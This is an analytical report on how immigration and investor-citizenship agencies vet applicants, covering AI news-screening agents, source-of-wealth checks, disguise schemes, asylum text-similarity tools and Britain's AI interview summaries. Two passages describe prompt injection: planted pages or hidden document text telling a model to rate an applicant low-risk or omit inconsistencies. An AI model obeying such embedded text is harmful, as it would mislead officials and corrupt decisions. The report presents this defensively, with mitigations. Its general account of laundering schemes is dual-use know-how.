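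All three studies suggest that language models could reduce the number of innocent people whom investigators pursue. An immigration agency would still need to run its own test, using its applicants' names and scripts, before letting a model clear anyone.

### Searching the news

A simple adverse-media search combines a name with words such as "fraud" or "arrested". It returns many false hits because it matches words regardless of their meaning, so a page containing "arrested development" counts as a hit. A language model can read the whole page. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a research agent that does this. The agent takes the top ten Google results for a name and scores each page from 0 to 1 on whether it describes a person of that name, how negative it is, and how risky the person's activities are.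 It averages each of these scores across the pages, and the model then writes an overall score with reasons.

Across three models, sanctioned people averaged scores of 0.73 to 0.86, while a "clean" group averaged 0.02 to 0.03. But the test was easier than real screening. The clean group consisted of leading computer scientists, whose search results are probably full of their own research, whereas an ordinary applicant's results may be mostly about other people. For the sanctioned group, the agent may just have found the sanctions notices. People whom financial regulators had penalised or warned about are a better comparison for an applicant hiding a fraud, and they averaged only 0.17 to 0.18.

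Common names are a particular weakness because the agent first checks only whether a page describes someone with the applicant's name, so a report about a convicted namesake passes. An agency should require a second matching detail, such as a birth date, employer or home town, before connecting an article to an applicant. Chernakov and colleagues also searched only English-language sources, so they would have missed a scandal covered only by the local press in another language.

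An applicant can influence what such an agent finds in three ways:

- They can have reports removed, by paying a website or threatening to sue. In the EU, people can also ask a search engine to drop outdated results for their name, although the article itself stays online. Many have good reason to ask, so a removal is not evidence of guilt. Paper records can vanish too. Files describes an investigator who found a court's index entry for a case involving an applicant, but the case file was missing.
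- They can flood the results with flattering interviews, press releases and profiles. If one of ten pages reports a fraud and scores 0.9 for negativity, and the other nine score 0, the average is 0.09. If an eleventh page pushes the report out of the top ten, the average is 0. The agent's final step considers each page's score as well as the average, so it might notice a single bad report, but only if the search returned it.
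- They can plant pages for the agent itself. A page could contain false facts, or text that human readers cannot see but the model can, such as an instruction to rate the person as low-risk. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Chernakov and colleagues did not test the agent against any of these methods. An agency could reduce the risk by searching in the applicant's languages, looking up their companies as well as their name, and checking court and company records directly. The software should treat everything on a web page as evidence and never as an instruction. It should also show an officer the most serious credible report, because an average can hide it.

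False reports can also harm honest applicants. A business rival may pay for an accusation, and a government may use the newspapers it controls to accuse a dissident of fraud. De Blois advises investigators to ask who published an allegation and why. Even a dozen articles copied from the same original count as only one source.

### Wrong entries and how to correct them

Suppliers of commercial databases add their own entries from news reports and other sources, and some of these are wrong. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the World-Check database, apologised and paid damages to Finsbury Park Mosque in London after the database had placed the mosque in its terrorism category. Labels can also be wrong because staff apply them loosely. When Monzo reviewed 461 customers it had treated as politically exposed or as connected to such people, it removed the label from 145, or 31%, because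 they had never met the definition. Monzo had relied on an outside supplier for the first flag and on its own staff to confirm it, so it is unclear from the FCA's account who made the mistakes.

A supplier that merges records from different lists may also combine two people by mistake, so that every customer of its database sees one person's crimes under the other's name. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a safeguard in which one language model classifies whether two records match and another looks for reasons the result may be wrong. If their results differ, a person decides. This should catch some errors, but two models that share a weakness, such as poor transliteration of Arabic, may both give the wrong answer.

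If a database supplier added false information to an entry, a person in the EU or Britain can use data protection law to ask what the company holds about them and have errors corrected. But they need to know which database the agency used, and an agency that refuses an application because of "adverse information" may not tell them. After a correction, an agency that keeps its own copy of the database must also update it.

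If the supplier has accurately copied a government list, the person has to ask that government to remove the entry. OFAC, for example, accepts petitions for removal. Removal can take a long time, and an immigration agency may have to decide the application before then.

A namesake can't solve the problem by having the entry corrected, because it is accurate but describes someone else. They need the agency to record that it has already cleared them. The US Department of Homeland Security offers these travellers a redress number, which they can add to airline bookings. A visa office could similarly record which details ruled out the match and apply that finding to the person's later applications. It should check again if the list entry changes, since a new alias or birth date might show that the applicant is the listed person after all. Starling had to update its alert system to deal with this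 problem.

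## Tracing money and background in investor citizenship

A watchlist contains only people a government has already noticed. A politician who took bribes for years but was never charged can pass a document check, a face comparison and a name search without forging anything. The only sign of trouble may be a fortune too large for their salary. This problem is most serious in investor citizenship, where a country grants citizenship for a payment or investment. More than 100,000 people have bought citizenship of five Caribbean states since 1984, according to Gestión's *Islas caribeñas quieren salvar sus lucrativos pasaportes dorados ante amenazas de UE* (2026). Buyers rarely have to live in or even visit the country, so officials have to find out almost everything about them before granting citizenship.

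### Who checks an applicant, and who pays them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) studied these programmes together in *Misuse of Citizenship and Residency by Investment Programmes* (2023). Their report also covers "golden visas", which sell residence instead of citizenship. The table combines the report's account with the vetting stages in Joseph and Turksen's *Harnessing AI for due diligence in CBI Programmes* (2022).

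| Who checks | What they look at | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent, often a law firm | Identity papers, sanctions lists, a first look at the source of the money | The applicant, in some countries by commission on each successful case |
| Bank that receives the money | The customer's identity and the origin of the payment | Its customers |
| Private due diligence firm | Court and company records, press reports, interviews, undisclosed businesses | Usually the government, but the applicant in some residence programmes |
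| Police and financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions | Criminal records, warrants, Interpol, suspicious payments | The state |
| Government investment unit | Earlier visa refusals, everyone else's findings, a final risk assessment | The state, which also earns money from the programme |

A minister or the cabinet then often makes the decision.

Several of the people who check applicants lose money when an applicant fails. Some agents must bring in a minimum number of applicants each year to keep their licence. Patrick Peters, who runs a migration firm, told IMI Daily's *Behind the Scenes of CBI Screening* that firms like his have an incentive to take clients on, so nobody should rely on their checks alone. Many due diligence firms have a different conflict of interest, because they also work privately for the very rich and may have to investigate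 their own clients. Ireland's residence programme, which closed in 2023, required applicants to supply the due diligence report themselves. An applicant under such a rule can commission several reports and submit the most favourable one.

The multiple layers of checks that defenders of the programmes rely on add little if they all fail together, as with combined identity checks. If three independent layers each miss 20% of unsuitable applicants, only 0.8% get past all three. But if the agent and the government unit both assume that the bank has checked the money, 20% get through. The FATF/OECD report warns about this kind of reliance on other parties' checks. Britain may have had this problem. David Lesperance, an adviser with 35 years in the business, told IMI Daily that the country once relied on checks by financial institutions that cared more about attracting assets. Britain closed its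 investor route in 2022, partly because of financial crime.

Police databases are harder for an applicant to influence. Caribbean states pool their searches through a regional centre, which is sensible for small countries, but the centre still finds little about a criminal unknown to every participating police force.

### What it means to establish the source of wealth

Investigators distinguish the source of funds, meaning where a particular payment came from, from the source of wealth, meaning how the applicant came to own everything they have. A criminal can pay a $200,000 fee out of an honest salary and then use the new passport to move stolen millions, so checking only where the fee came from is not enough.

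To establish the source of wealth, an investigator lists the events that produced the money and looks for evidence of each one from someone other than the applicant. Suppose an applicant declares $6 million and reports selling a factory for $4 million, receiving $1 million in dividends and inheriting a flat worth $400,000. The buyer's accounts, the tax returns and the probate file should confirm these events. If tax and living costs came to about $900,000, the events explain $4.5 million, and the investigator has to ask about the other $1.5 million. The applicant's shares may have risen in value, for example. A gap is a reason to ask questions, but honest people who kept poor records will have gaps too.

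### How applicants disguise it

The simplest way to avoid scrutiny is to have a relative apply. Portugal told FATF/OECD that the spouses of politically exposed people were applying for its golden visas as the main applicant. Once the spouse had residence, the politically exposed person applied for family reunification, expecting an easier check. In a Chinese case, a man under investigation for bribery gave his wife the money for a residence application. Officials should therefore trace the wealth back to whoever first earned it, even if that person does not appear on the form.

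Companies can hide an owner even when every document is genuine. For example, a firm in one country may belong to a second firm elsewhere, whose registered shareholder is a nominee, a person who holds shares on paper for someone else. Each registry will confirm its own extract, but the real owner appears in none of them. Sometimes the business itself reveals the arrangement. Malta's financial intelligence unit looked into a local company that was brokering the sale of an oil rig, although the man running it had never worked in oil and gas. One of the politically exposed people behind the deal was applying for Maltese citizenship while under investigation for corruption in his home country, and Malta refused him.

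Borrowed money can pass for an investment. Britain described a scheme in which a husband's company lent an applicant £1 million on condition that it went straight to his wife's company, which sent it abroad. The applicant never controlled the money and paid £200,000 for the service. A later scheme simulated a £2 million investment for £400,000. The organisers could then reuse the same money for the next client, which is why the FATF/OECD report calls this a "money merry-go-round".

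Property schemes work in a similar way. In Cyprus, investors paid far more than a building was worth and the developer secretly returned part of the price to a foreign account. In Greece, companies bought properties for less than €100,000 and sold them to foreigners who needed to invest at least €250,000 for a residence permit. The companies then rented the properties back at inflated rents, probably to refund the buyers. A forgery detector would not flag the contracts or bank transfers, and the issuers would confirm them. An independent valuation would have been more useful.

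Some applicants move money through informal dealers who pay out abroad without a bank transfer, which breaks the trail. Bangladesh found many of its citizens in foreign investor programmes but no record that they had registered the transfers as its law requires. A broken trail is weak evidence that the money came from crime, since most people who use these dealers may only be avoiding limits on taking money out of their country.

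### What checks missed and what officials approved anyway

When an unsuitable person gets a passport, either the checks missed the problem or someone approved the application despite it. Better detection can help only in the first case.

Cyprus granted citizenship to 6,779 people through its investor programme between 2007 and August 2020. A commission of inquiry led by Myron Nicolatos, a former Supreme Court president, found that about 53% of the grants were unlawful. According to IFC Review's *Cyprus golden passports inquiry's report published*, these went to 3,609 people, all of them investors' relatives or company managers whom the law did not cover. The attorney-general had warned in 2015 and 2016 that granting citizenship to relatives might be unlawful. The interior ministry ignored the advice and the cabinet kept approving applications, according to Cyprus Mail's *Interior ministry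 ignored opinion of the AG, passport inquiry head says* (2021).

By the commission's reasoning, the law gave the cabinet no power to naturalise a typical investor's wife, even if she had told the truth about being his wife. A perfect fraud detector would have passed her file, so the commission's reasoning does not fit MalaysiaNow (2021), which attributed the 53% to poor background checks.

The commission also classed 597 grants, or 8.8%, as high-risk. This group is a better place to look for missed fraud, although a high-risk label does not prove fraud. Cyprus missed at least one serious case, in which a man wanted abroad for fraud became Cypriot using a passport and birth certificate he had obtained from another country under a false identity. OCCRP's *Cyprus to revoke 45 golden visas issued illegally* recounts that the government ended the programme only after Al Jazeera secretly filmed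 officials apparently offering to help a foreigner with a criminal record.

| Case | What happened | Could better detection have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' relatives in Cyprus | The cabinet approved them despite legal warnings | No |
| Fugitive with a false identity in Cyprus | The checks did not reveal who he was | Yes, for example by searching his fingerprints |
| Founder of a dark-web marketplace, Antigua and Barbuda | He obtained citizenship for himself and his spouse | Possibly, by tracing his cryptocurrency, if he was already trading |
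| Three politically connected people in Malta, 2016 | They passed a four-tier check in which officials had discretion | Unclear |
| Oil rig applicant in Malta | The financial intelligence unit found him and Malta refused | It worked |

Outsiders cannot tell whether the four tiers found nothing in the cases Malta approved in 2016 or an official set aside their findings. Malta has since removed that discretion. A government could settle such questions by recording each tier's recommendation before the decision, in a log that the minister cannot edit, and publishing how many people it naturalised against advice. The FATF/OECD report recommends keeping records of how officials reach decisions and publishing how many applications they grant and refuse.

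Checks made at the time of application cannot detect crimes the applicant commits later. Many countries do not monitor people after they buy citizenship, although a yearly search of sanctions lists and Interpol databases would cost little. Whether a government can revoke citizenship because of what it finds is a separate legal question.

### Linking applicants to each other

Comparing files can expose bulk forgery, and also investment schemes in which each file alone shows an ordinary purchase. Greek authorities found a Hong Kong company that had sent money to several unconnected applicants, all of whom bought property through the same estate agency. In another case, Iraqi investors obtained their permits and then resold the properties to other Iraqi applicants, with the same legal representatives present each time.

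Software can search for these patterns with network analysis. It treats each applicant, address, employer, company, agent and bank account as a point and links any two that a document connects. It then looks for clusters, such as ten applicants whose money came from one account, and for loops, where the money invested returns to the lender. Loops are harder to find because organisers usually send the money offshore, where the agency cannot follow it. The agency may still notice that several investments went to companies with the same director.

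Most connections between applicants are innocent. If the law requires applicants to use one of 20 authorised agents, everyone shares an agent with many strangers. A shared detail should therefore count for more when fewer applicants share it. One simple weight is log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of applicants and n is the number who share the detail. Among 10,000 applicants, an agent with 1,000 clients gets a weight of 1, while a bank account used to pay for six people gets 3.2.

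The software also finds many coincidences, because it compares every applicant with every other. Ten thousand applicants form about 50 million pairs. If only one pair in 10,000 shares an unusual detail by chance, the software will produce 5,000 false links. Families, colleagues and neighbours add more innocent links. An investigator should look for several independent links before treating a cluster as suspicious. The investigator should also not assume that everyone in the cluster knew about the scheme, since organisers also defraud their own clients.

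The benefit would grow if countries compared their files. Applicants refused by one programme can try another, and some people collect several passports. Surak (2024) describes a money-laundering gang in Singapore whose members held passports from Cambodia, Cyprus, Dominica, Saint Kitts, Turkey and Vanuatu, all of which had investor programmes. Police seized or froze more than $2 billion of the gang's assets.

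Training a model on past cases to recognise dishonest applicants is less promising than using explicit rules. Joseph and Turksen favour machine learning but concede that there is little organised historical data on which activities or transactions should trigger an alert. A model trained on past decisions would also learn from mistaken ones. In Cyprus, for example, it would have learned to approve investors' relatives because the cabinet did. A rule that flags an account paying for several unrelated applicants needs no training data, and an officer can explain it to the applicant.

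### Reading foreign records, and records nobody should trust

A small island's investment unit may receive files in Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi in the same week. Due diligence firms already run automated searches in many languages, which the FATF/OECD report describes as particularly useful for countries that cannot afford to run their own. Language models can also read a company's annual filings, list who owned it each year and compare the dividends it paid with those the applicant declared. The model should attach the original passage to each figure so that a translator can check the important ones. Joseph and Turksen did not test such a system, and an agency would need to measure how often a model misreads share registers before relying on the model.

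Many of the records that matter are not online. Files, the investigator who described the front companies of a Beirut applicant's brother, says that even American databases have large gaps in court, licensing and criminal records. He relies on conversations with neighbours and former business partners whom the applicant did not name. In his experience, a flawless application comes from a very clever fraudster or an engineer, and more often the engineer. An agency would therefore learn little about applicants' honesty from software that rewarded tidy paperwork.

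Records are least reliable where the applicant has powerful friends. An ally who runs the company registry can enter false information, and an ally in the police can issue a genuine certificate that wrongly says the applicant has no criminal record. An AI system that reads ten documents from such a registry is still relying on one source. The agency needs evidence that the ally cannot control, such as a foreign buyer's accounts, records from a bank in another country, or testimony from a former employee who has emigrated. Official records can also wrongly incriminate an applicant, as when a government opens a criminal case against a businessman because he funds the opposition.

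An agency that refuses every applicant with missing records would reject an honest trader whose bank was destroyed in a war, but could approve a minister's cousin who has corrupt money and complete paperwork.

### The argument over vetting, and the ruling against Malta

Defenders say the criticism is out of date. Abbas, in *How to Interpret the FATF-OECD Report*, argues that nearly all citizenship programmes already have the safeguards that FATF and the OECD recommend. Peters calls Caribbean vetting the most comprehensive in the industry, with interviews, outside investigators and police checks. Both speak from within the industry, but they have a fair point that governments run their own checks after the agent's biased one. The FATF/OECD report itself accepts that many applicants earned their money legitimately.

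Critics reply that a government selling citizenship has a financial reason not to refuse applicants. In the five Caribbean states, the programmes brought in an average of 6.5% of GDP between 2019 and 2023, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟限加勒比海五國 2028 年前終止「黃金護照」計畫* (葉, 2026). It also relays the EU's complaint that high volumes, low refusal rates and fast processing prevent thorough checks. Refusal rates could also be low because agents screen their clients well. FATF and the OECD collected cases, but these do not provide a missed-fraud rate, and the defenders do not offer one either. Governments could estimate one by sending invented applicants with hidden problems through the whole process. The report suggests a cheaper test: occasionally asking two firms to investigate the same applicant and comparing the results.

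The EU's highest court did not need to decide how good the vetting was. Malta offered citizenship to people who paid the government €600,000 or €750,000, bought or rented a home and gave €10,000 to a charity or similar body. They also needed three years' legal residence, or one year if they paid the higher sum. In its defence Malta described an eleven-step procedure and a minister who was free to refuse. The ruling of 29 April 2025, Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Malta* (2025), found against it. The reasoning runs as follows:

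1. Each member state decides who its nationals are, but it must respect EU law when it does so.
2. Maltese citizenship automatically brings EU citizenship, and the other member states have to recognise it. They do so because they trust that nationality rests on a "special relationship of solidarity and good faith" between a state and its people.
3. A state breaks that trust if it essentially grants nationality in exchange for payments or investments fixed in advance.
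4. Malta's scheme did this. Applicants had to be physically present only to give biometric data and to take the oath, and an extra €150,000 cut two years off the residence requirement.
5. The background checks did not change the result. They could rule out a risky buyer, but they did not ask whether the applicant's situation justified making them Maltese.

The fifth step answers the defenders' case, at least within the EU, because better vetting would have reduced the number of buyers but the scheme would still have been a sale. Government of Malta (2025) said it respected the decision and would bring its rules into line. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *EU Court of Justice puts an end to harmful citizenship-by-investment schemes*, welcomed the ruling for the anti-corruption group Transparency International as closing a door to corrupt buyers, although the court's objection applies equally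 to honest ones.

The EU now takes a similar position towards the Caribbean, where the ruling does not apply but the EU controls visa-free travel to most of Europe. In a letter of 25 June 2026, it asked Antigua and Barbuda to end its programme by 1 June 2028, and the government said that the other four states had received the same request. SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026) reported that the government interprets the EU's new rules to mean that a programme's existence is enough to suspend visa-free travel, however rigorous the checks. The EU also asked for stricter vetting by September 2026 while the programmes continue. In the United States, a presidential proclamation of December 2025 had already suspended immigrant, visitor and student visas for nationals of Antigua and Barbuda and of Dominica, citing citizenship without residence as a reason.

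Such measures also affect people who were born on the islands and never bought citizenship. Governments have responded differently. St Kitts and Nevis announced on 13 November 2026 that it would wind down its programme, the oldest in the world (The Rio Times, *St Kitts to Wind Down Citizenship Sales*, 2026). Dominica is seeking a deal with the EU (The Rio Times, *Dominica Defends Passport Sales Amid EU Push*, 2026).

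Even if countries stopped selling citizenship, buyers would still hold their passports, and visa offices will keep receiving them for years. The FATF/OECD report suggests that these passports state that the holder obtained citizenship by investment and list any earlier names. Until countries do that, a visa officer can ask for every nationality the applicant has held and search each country's records. Buying a passport is legal where the country sells it, so a purchase justifies checking the earlier records but isn't evidence that the applicant has something to hide.

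## Reading applicants' statements

Investigators can usually check an investor's wealth against financial accounts and registers, but an asylum seeker may have little to offer except a written statement of what happened and their answers at an interview. Other applications also depend on statements, such as a couple's description of how they met. Agencies use software to compare statements from many applicants, which can expose copied stories. They also use it to summarize long files for the officers who decide.

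### How text-similarity tools work

USCIS announced its best-known tool of this kind, Asylum Text Analytics, in 2022. According to the department's inventory, DHS (2025), it scanned the narrative sections of asylum forms for common language patterns to find "plagiarism-based fraud". Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reported that DHS had shut it down by the end of 2024. A later inventory lists a tool that does much the same job, the Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model. Alma's *What employers should know about USCIS's use of artificial intelligence*, a guide from a company that handles work visas, says the directorate for refugee and asylum cases uses it to highlight similar passages, and that officers make the decisions.

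DHS describes the purpose of these tools but not their workings in any detail. A typical text-similarity tool works in five steps:

1. Software turns scanned forms into text and removes wording that many files share for ordinary reasons, such as the questions on the form.
2. It splits each statement into passages of a sentence or two, because a preparer may copy one episode and change the rest.
3. It turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
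4. It scores how similar the vectors are. If 100,000 statements have 40 passages each, the passages form about 8 trillion pairs, so the software uses an index to find each passage's closest neighbours without comparing every pair.
5. It links statements that share several near-copies, groups the linked ones and shows an officer the matching passages side by side.

The simplest vector counts how often each word occurs. Take three invented sentences:

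- A: "The police came to my house at night and beat my father."
- B: "Police came to our house at night and beat my brother."
- C: "Officers arrived after dark and assaulted my dad."

The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as in face comparison. It is 1 for identical counts and 0 for sentences with no words in common. A and B score 0.81, but A and C, which describe the same event, score only 0.28. A preparer can therefore avoid a high score on word counts by paraphrasing. Newer tools use a neural network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so A and C would score highly. The name of the current DHS model suggests that it makes this kind of comparison.

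### Copied stories and shared experiences

The argument for these tools is that some preparers work in bulk, and comparing their files can reveal fraud that isn't apparent in any single one. An investigation in New York had led to charges against 30 people by March 2014. GAO found that USCIS had granted asylum to 829 applicants associated with the accused attorneys and preparers, and that immigration courts had granted it to another 3,709. Officials concluded that thousands of Chinese applications from a small number of law firms contained invented details of persecution, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese clients of New York ‘asylum mill’ lawyers may face deportation threat*.

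Some of the 4,538 grants may have been for true claims, because a dishonest preparer can have clients with true stories. It is also unknown how many of the grants a similarity tool would have prevented.

Applicants' statements can be similar for many innocent reasons. A lawyer may use the same structure for every client. An interpreter puts different people's words into the same stock phrases, and translation software can turn several expressions into one English sentence. Neighbours who fled the same raid will describe the same events. An applicant without a lawyer may copy a sentence from a friend's form because it is true of them too, which is not fraud.

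Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* criticises Asylum Text Analytics, noting that applications must be in English and that many asylum seekers have no lawyer. Yael Schacher of Refugees International asked whether officers let applicants explain a flagged passage. In December 2022 the organisation requested records on how the agency trained the tool, how officers used its reports and how it affected people without lawyers. The clinic and the law firm sued two years later to obtain them. *Talking Politics Online* (2023) went further and argued that automating any part of the evaluation of credibility builds in misconceptions about how credibility appears in language.

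How strongly a match between statements suggests copying depends on how often honest applicants would produce the same match. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are invented and copied, and 45 of those 50 contain the same passage. If the passage describes a raid that 30% of the honest applicants lived through, and they all describe it the same way, it also appears in 285 honest statements, so only 14% of the statements containing it are invented. If the passage contains an odd detail that one honest applicant in 1,000 would share by chance, it appears in about one honest statement, and 98% of the statements containing it are invented.

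When statements resemble each other, an officer should give little weight to a shared type of persecution if it is common, and much more to a shared arbitrary detail, such as the same misspelt name of a police commander in towns far apart. A better language model therefore doesn't necessarily detect fraud better. A tool that recognises meaning will catch a preparer who paraphrases, but it will also link more honest people who suffered the same thing.

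An agency can reduce these false alarms by comparing statements with others from the same interpreter, law firm and region, so that phrases common to that group count for less. It could measure how many false alarms remain by running the tool on files that officers have already verified by other means. It also needs to know which software, such as machine translation, was used to turn the applicant's words into the text. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using a machine translation tool in June 2025, but the public inventory did not list it as deployed until about a year later.

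### What generative AI changes

The New York preparers could save time by reusing stories instead of writing a new one for each client. A chatbot can now write hundreds of accounts with different families, dates and injuries in an afternoon. A tool that compares their wording will find little overlap. A tool that compares their meaning may find only the features the preparer kept constant, such as the kind of persecution, but those are also the features that honest refugees from the same country are most likely to share.

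Even when each false story is unique, the preparer's phone number, address and bank account may appear in many files, and network analysis of the kind used on investors can find these links. Some details can also be checked, such as whether there was a demonstration in that town on that day. At an interview, an applicant with a false story has to answer questions about events they did not live through. But they can rehearse with a chatbot, and honest people who have been through violence often hesitate or mix up dates. The fluency of an applicant's answers is therefore weak evidence of whether the story is true.

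Honest applicants also use chatbots to translate their accounts, correct the grammar and put events in order, which a lawyer would otherwise do for a fee. But a chatbot may add a vivid detail that the applicant never mentioned or turn "around spring" into a date, and the applicant may not read English well enough to notice. If the applicant then gives a different answer at the interview, the officer sees a contradiction. Chatbots also reuse certain stock phrases, so a similarity tool may link applicants whose only connection is the program they used.

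An agency could limit the harm from errors in statements by accepting a version in the applicant's own language alongside the English one. If the two differ, the officer can see whether the error came from the translation. It would also help to ask at the start of the interview whether anything in the statement is wrong, as long as a correction does not itself count against the applicant.

### Detecting text written by AI

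Some detectors of AI-written text are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language also tend to choose common words and simple constructions.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as machine-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to 12%.

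Detectors have improved since then. In 2025 the economists Jabarian and Imas compared several on reviews, news articles, résumés and similar texts, and the best commercial product almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Those texts are very different from an account that an applicant dictated in Tigrinya, a friend translated and a chatbot edited. Even if a detector works as intended, its result on such an account is hard to interpret, because the chatbot supplied most of the words but not the facts.

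The main difficulty is that honest applicants also use AI, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to identify false statements. Suppose that 5% of statements are false, and that 80% of dishonest applicants and 60% of honest ones used AI to write theirs. In every 1,000 statements, the detector would flag 40 false ones and 570 true ones. Under 7% of the flagged statements would be false, compared with 5% of all statements. The flag becomes less useful as more honest people write with AI.

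Running a detector for AI-written text makes more sense where the rules require applicants to do their own writing, as in a language test. An agency assessing an account of persecution needs to know whether the events happened, so it has little reason to run one.

### Britain's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office uses two tools built on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a country from the department's policy notes, and all asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers have used it since April 2026.

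Neither tool is designed to detect fraud, but they matter here because officials judge an asylum seeker's honesty largely by whether the account is consistent. If a summary merges two arrests into one or omits the reason for a delay, a truthful applicant can appear dishonest.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which some caseworkers used an AI tool and a smaller group worked as usual.

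| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Outputs that specialists judged inaccurate or incomplete | 9% | No published figure |
| Users' doubts | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The confidence figures come from small surveys. There were 26 usable replies on summaries, so 23% is about six people, and 39 on policy search, so 5% is about two. The figures also measure how confident users felt, so they do not capture errors that caseworkers missed.

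The evaluation found no sign that either tool changed the quality of decisions. For the summaries, this is limited evidence about live use, where the Home Office checks only a sample. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed the faulty 9% before caseworkers could work from them.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported that specialists reviewed 203 live summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed, which is 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group, the campaign organisation that obtained the figures, compared them with the pilot's 9%, but the two rounds may have used different criteria, so it is unclear whether the tool got worse. The group estimated that the department processed about 70,000 cases in those months. If the sample was typical and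 each case had a summary, roughly 10,000 would have failed a second review.

The marking scheme may also understate the problem. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), drawing on a Home Office disclosure, reports that a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or less for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot fail it. Omissions are harder for a caseworker to notice than inconsistencies, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The pilot summaries also did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

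Ministers answer that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence, as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This objection is strong but perhaps incomplete, because some caseworkers in the pilot used the summary as a refresher, and someone who has already read a transcript could reasonably rely on notes the second time. The Home Office could settle the matter by measuring how much of each transcript caseworkers open before they decide.

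The efficiency gain is uncertain outside the pilot. Open Rights Group counted about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and found that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Other changes in staffing, policy or caseload could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tools slow decisions down, but they don't support a claim that the tools have speeded up the system either.

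There is even less evidence on policy search, and the minister confirmed in August 2026 that its testing had stopped. A wrong answer from policy search may do more damage than a bad summary, since one mistake about a country could influence many claims.

### The legal criticism

Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion on both tools. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) starts from the fact that they write new text instead of pointing to existing text, so they may filter out facts that the law obliges an official to consider. Several arguments follow from this:

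- A state must examine rigorously any claim that a person faces torture or inhuman treatment if returned. A process that risks inaccurate facts, without adequate safeguards, is unlikely to meet that standard.
- A public authority must make adequate enquiries before it acts. The Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not properly assess how accurate the tools are, whether they disadvantage some groups and whether a simpler alternative would do.
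- A decision that relies on a faulty summary may rest on a mistake of fact or ignore relevant evidence, and a court could overturn it for either reason.
- Fairness requires the department to tell applicants that it uses AI and to give them the output. Denying them the chance to correct a faulty summary would also breach data protection law.

The opinion presents one side's case, and the Home Office disputes much of it. The department says its completed equality assessments for both tools show that it is complying with its legal duties. It had not published them when Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reviewed the tools in June. They also report that the department does not require caseworkers to check AI output against the source material. Such a requirement would be narrower than one to read all the evidence, and arguably more useful.

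The argument about fairness seems the strongest, because the applicant is often the only person who would notice that something is missing from the summary. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the department neither shows them the summary nor tells them that it exists. Showing it to them before a decision would take little work, although a claimant might need a translation. The department must give reasons for a refusal, but these come later and may not reveal that a summary was at fault.

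The government's independent inspector of borders and immigration may look into the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's topics, but would not confirm any of them.

### Instructions hidden in submissions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may follow a sentence in an applicant's document that reads like an instruction, for example by leaving an inconsistency out of a summary. Planted web pages can exploit this weakness, called prompt injection, in a news search. In both cases, the text can be invisible to an officer.

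A tool's vulnerability to manipulation depends on who controls its input. Britain's interview summaries are based on transcripts, so a claimant would have to speak any instruction to the model aloud in front of an official. A tool that searches the government's own policy notes is also hard to manipulate. The risk is much greater when a model processes letters, certificates and statements that applicants upload.

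Hidden text does not prove an attack, because scanning software routinely adds an invisible layer of recognised text to a PDF to make it searchable. That layer often contains mistakes. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* attributes some of USCIS's mistaken requests for evidence to AI that reads such layers. Alma notes, however, that there is no public evidence that the agency uses AI to write its official correspondence. Even when hidden text is a real instruction to the AI, an agent may have added it without the applicant's knowledge.

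The first defence is to treat everything an applicant submits as data. The agency's program can keep its own instructions separate from the submission and tell the model to ignore any commands inside it. Developers train models to keep the two separate, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. Converting each page to an image and giving the model only the text visible in the image removes hidden text. Visible instructions remain, but an officer might spot them. Processing each document separately stops a sentence in one letter from affecting the summary of another.

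The agency should also assume that some attacks will succeed and give the model no power to decide. A model that can only fill in fixed fields for an officer cannot approve a case, lower a risk score or send a message, whatever instructions a document contains. The Evidence Classifier at USCIS needs even less freedom. It labels pages by type so that an officer can find a birth certificate among hundreds of pages. DHS calculated that the tool saved about 13,300 hours of scrolling in eight months. If it mislabels a page, the officer loses time but still reads the original.

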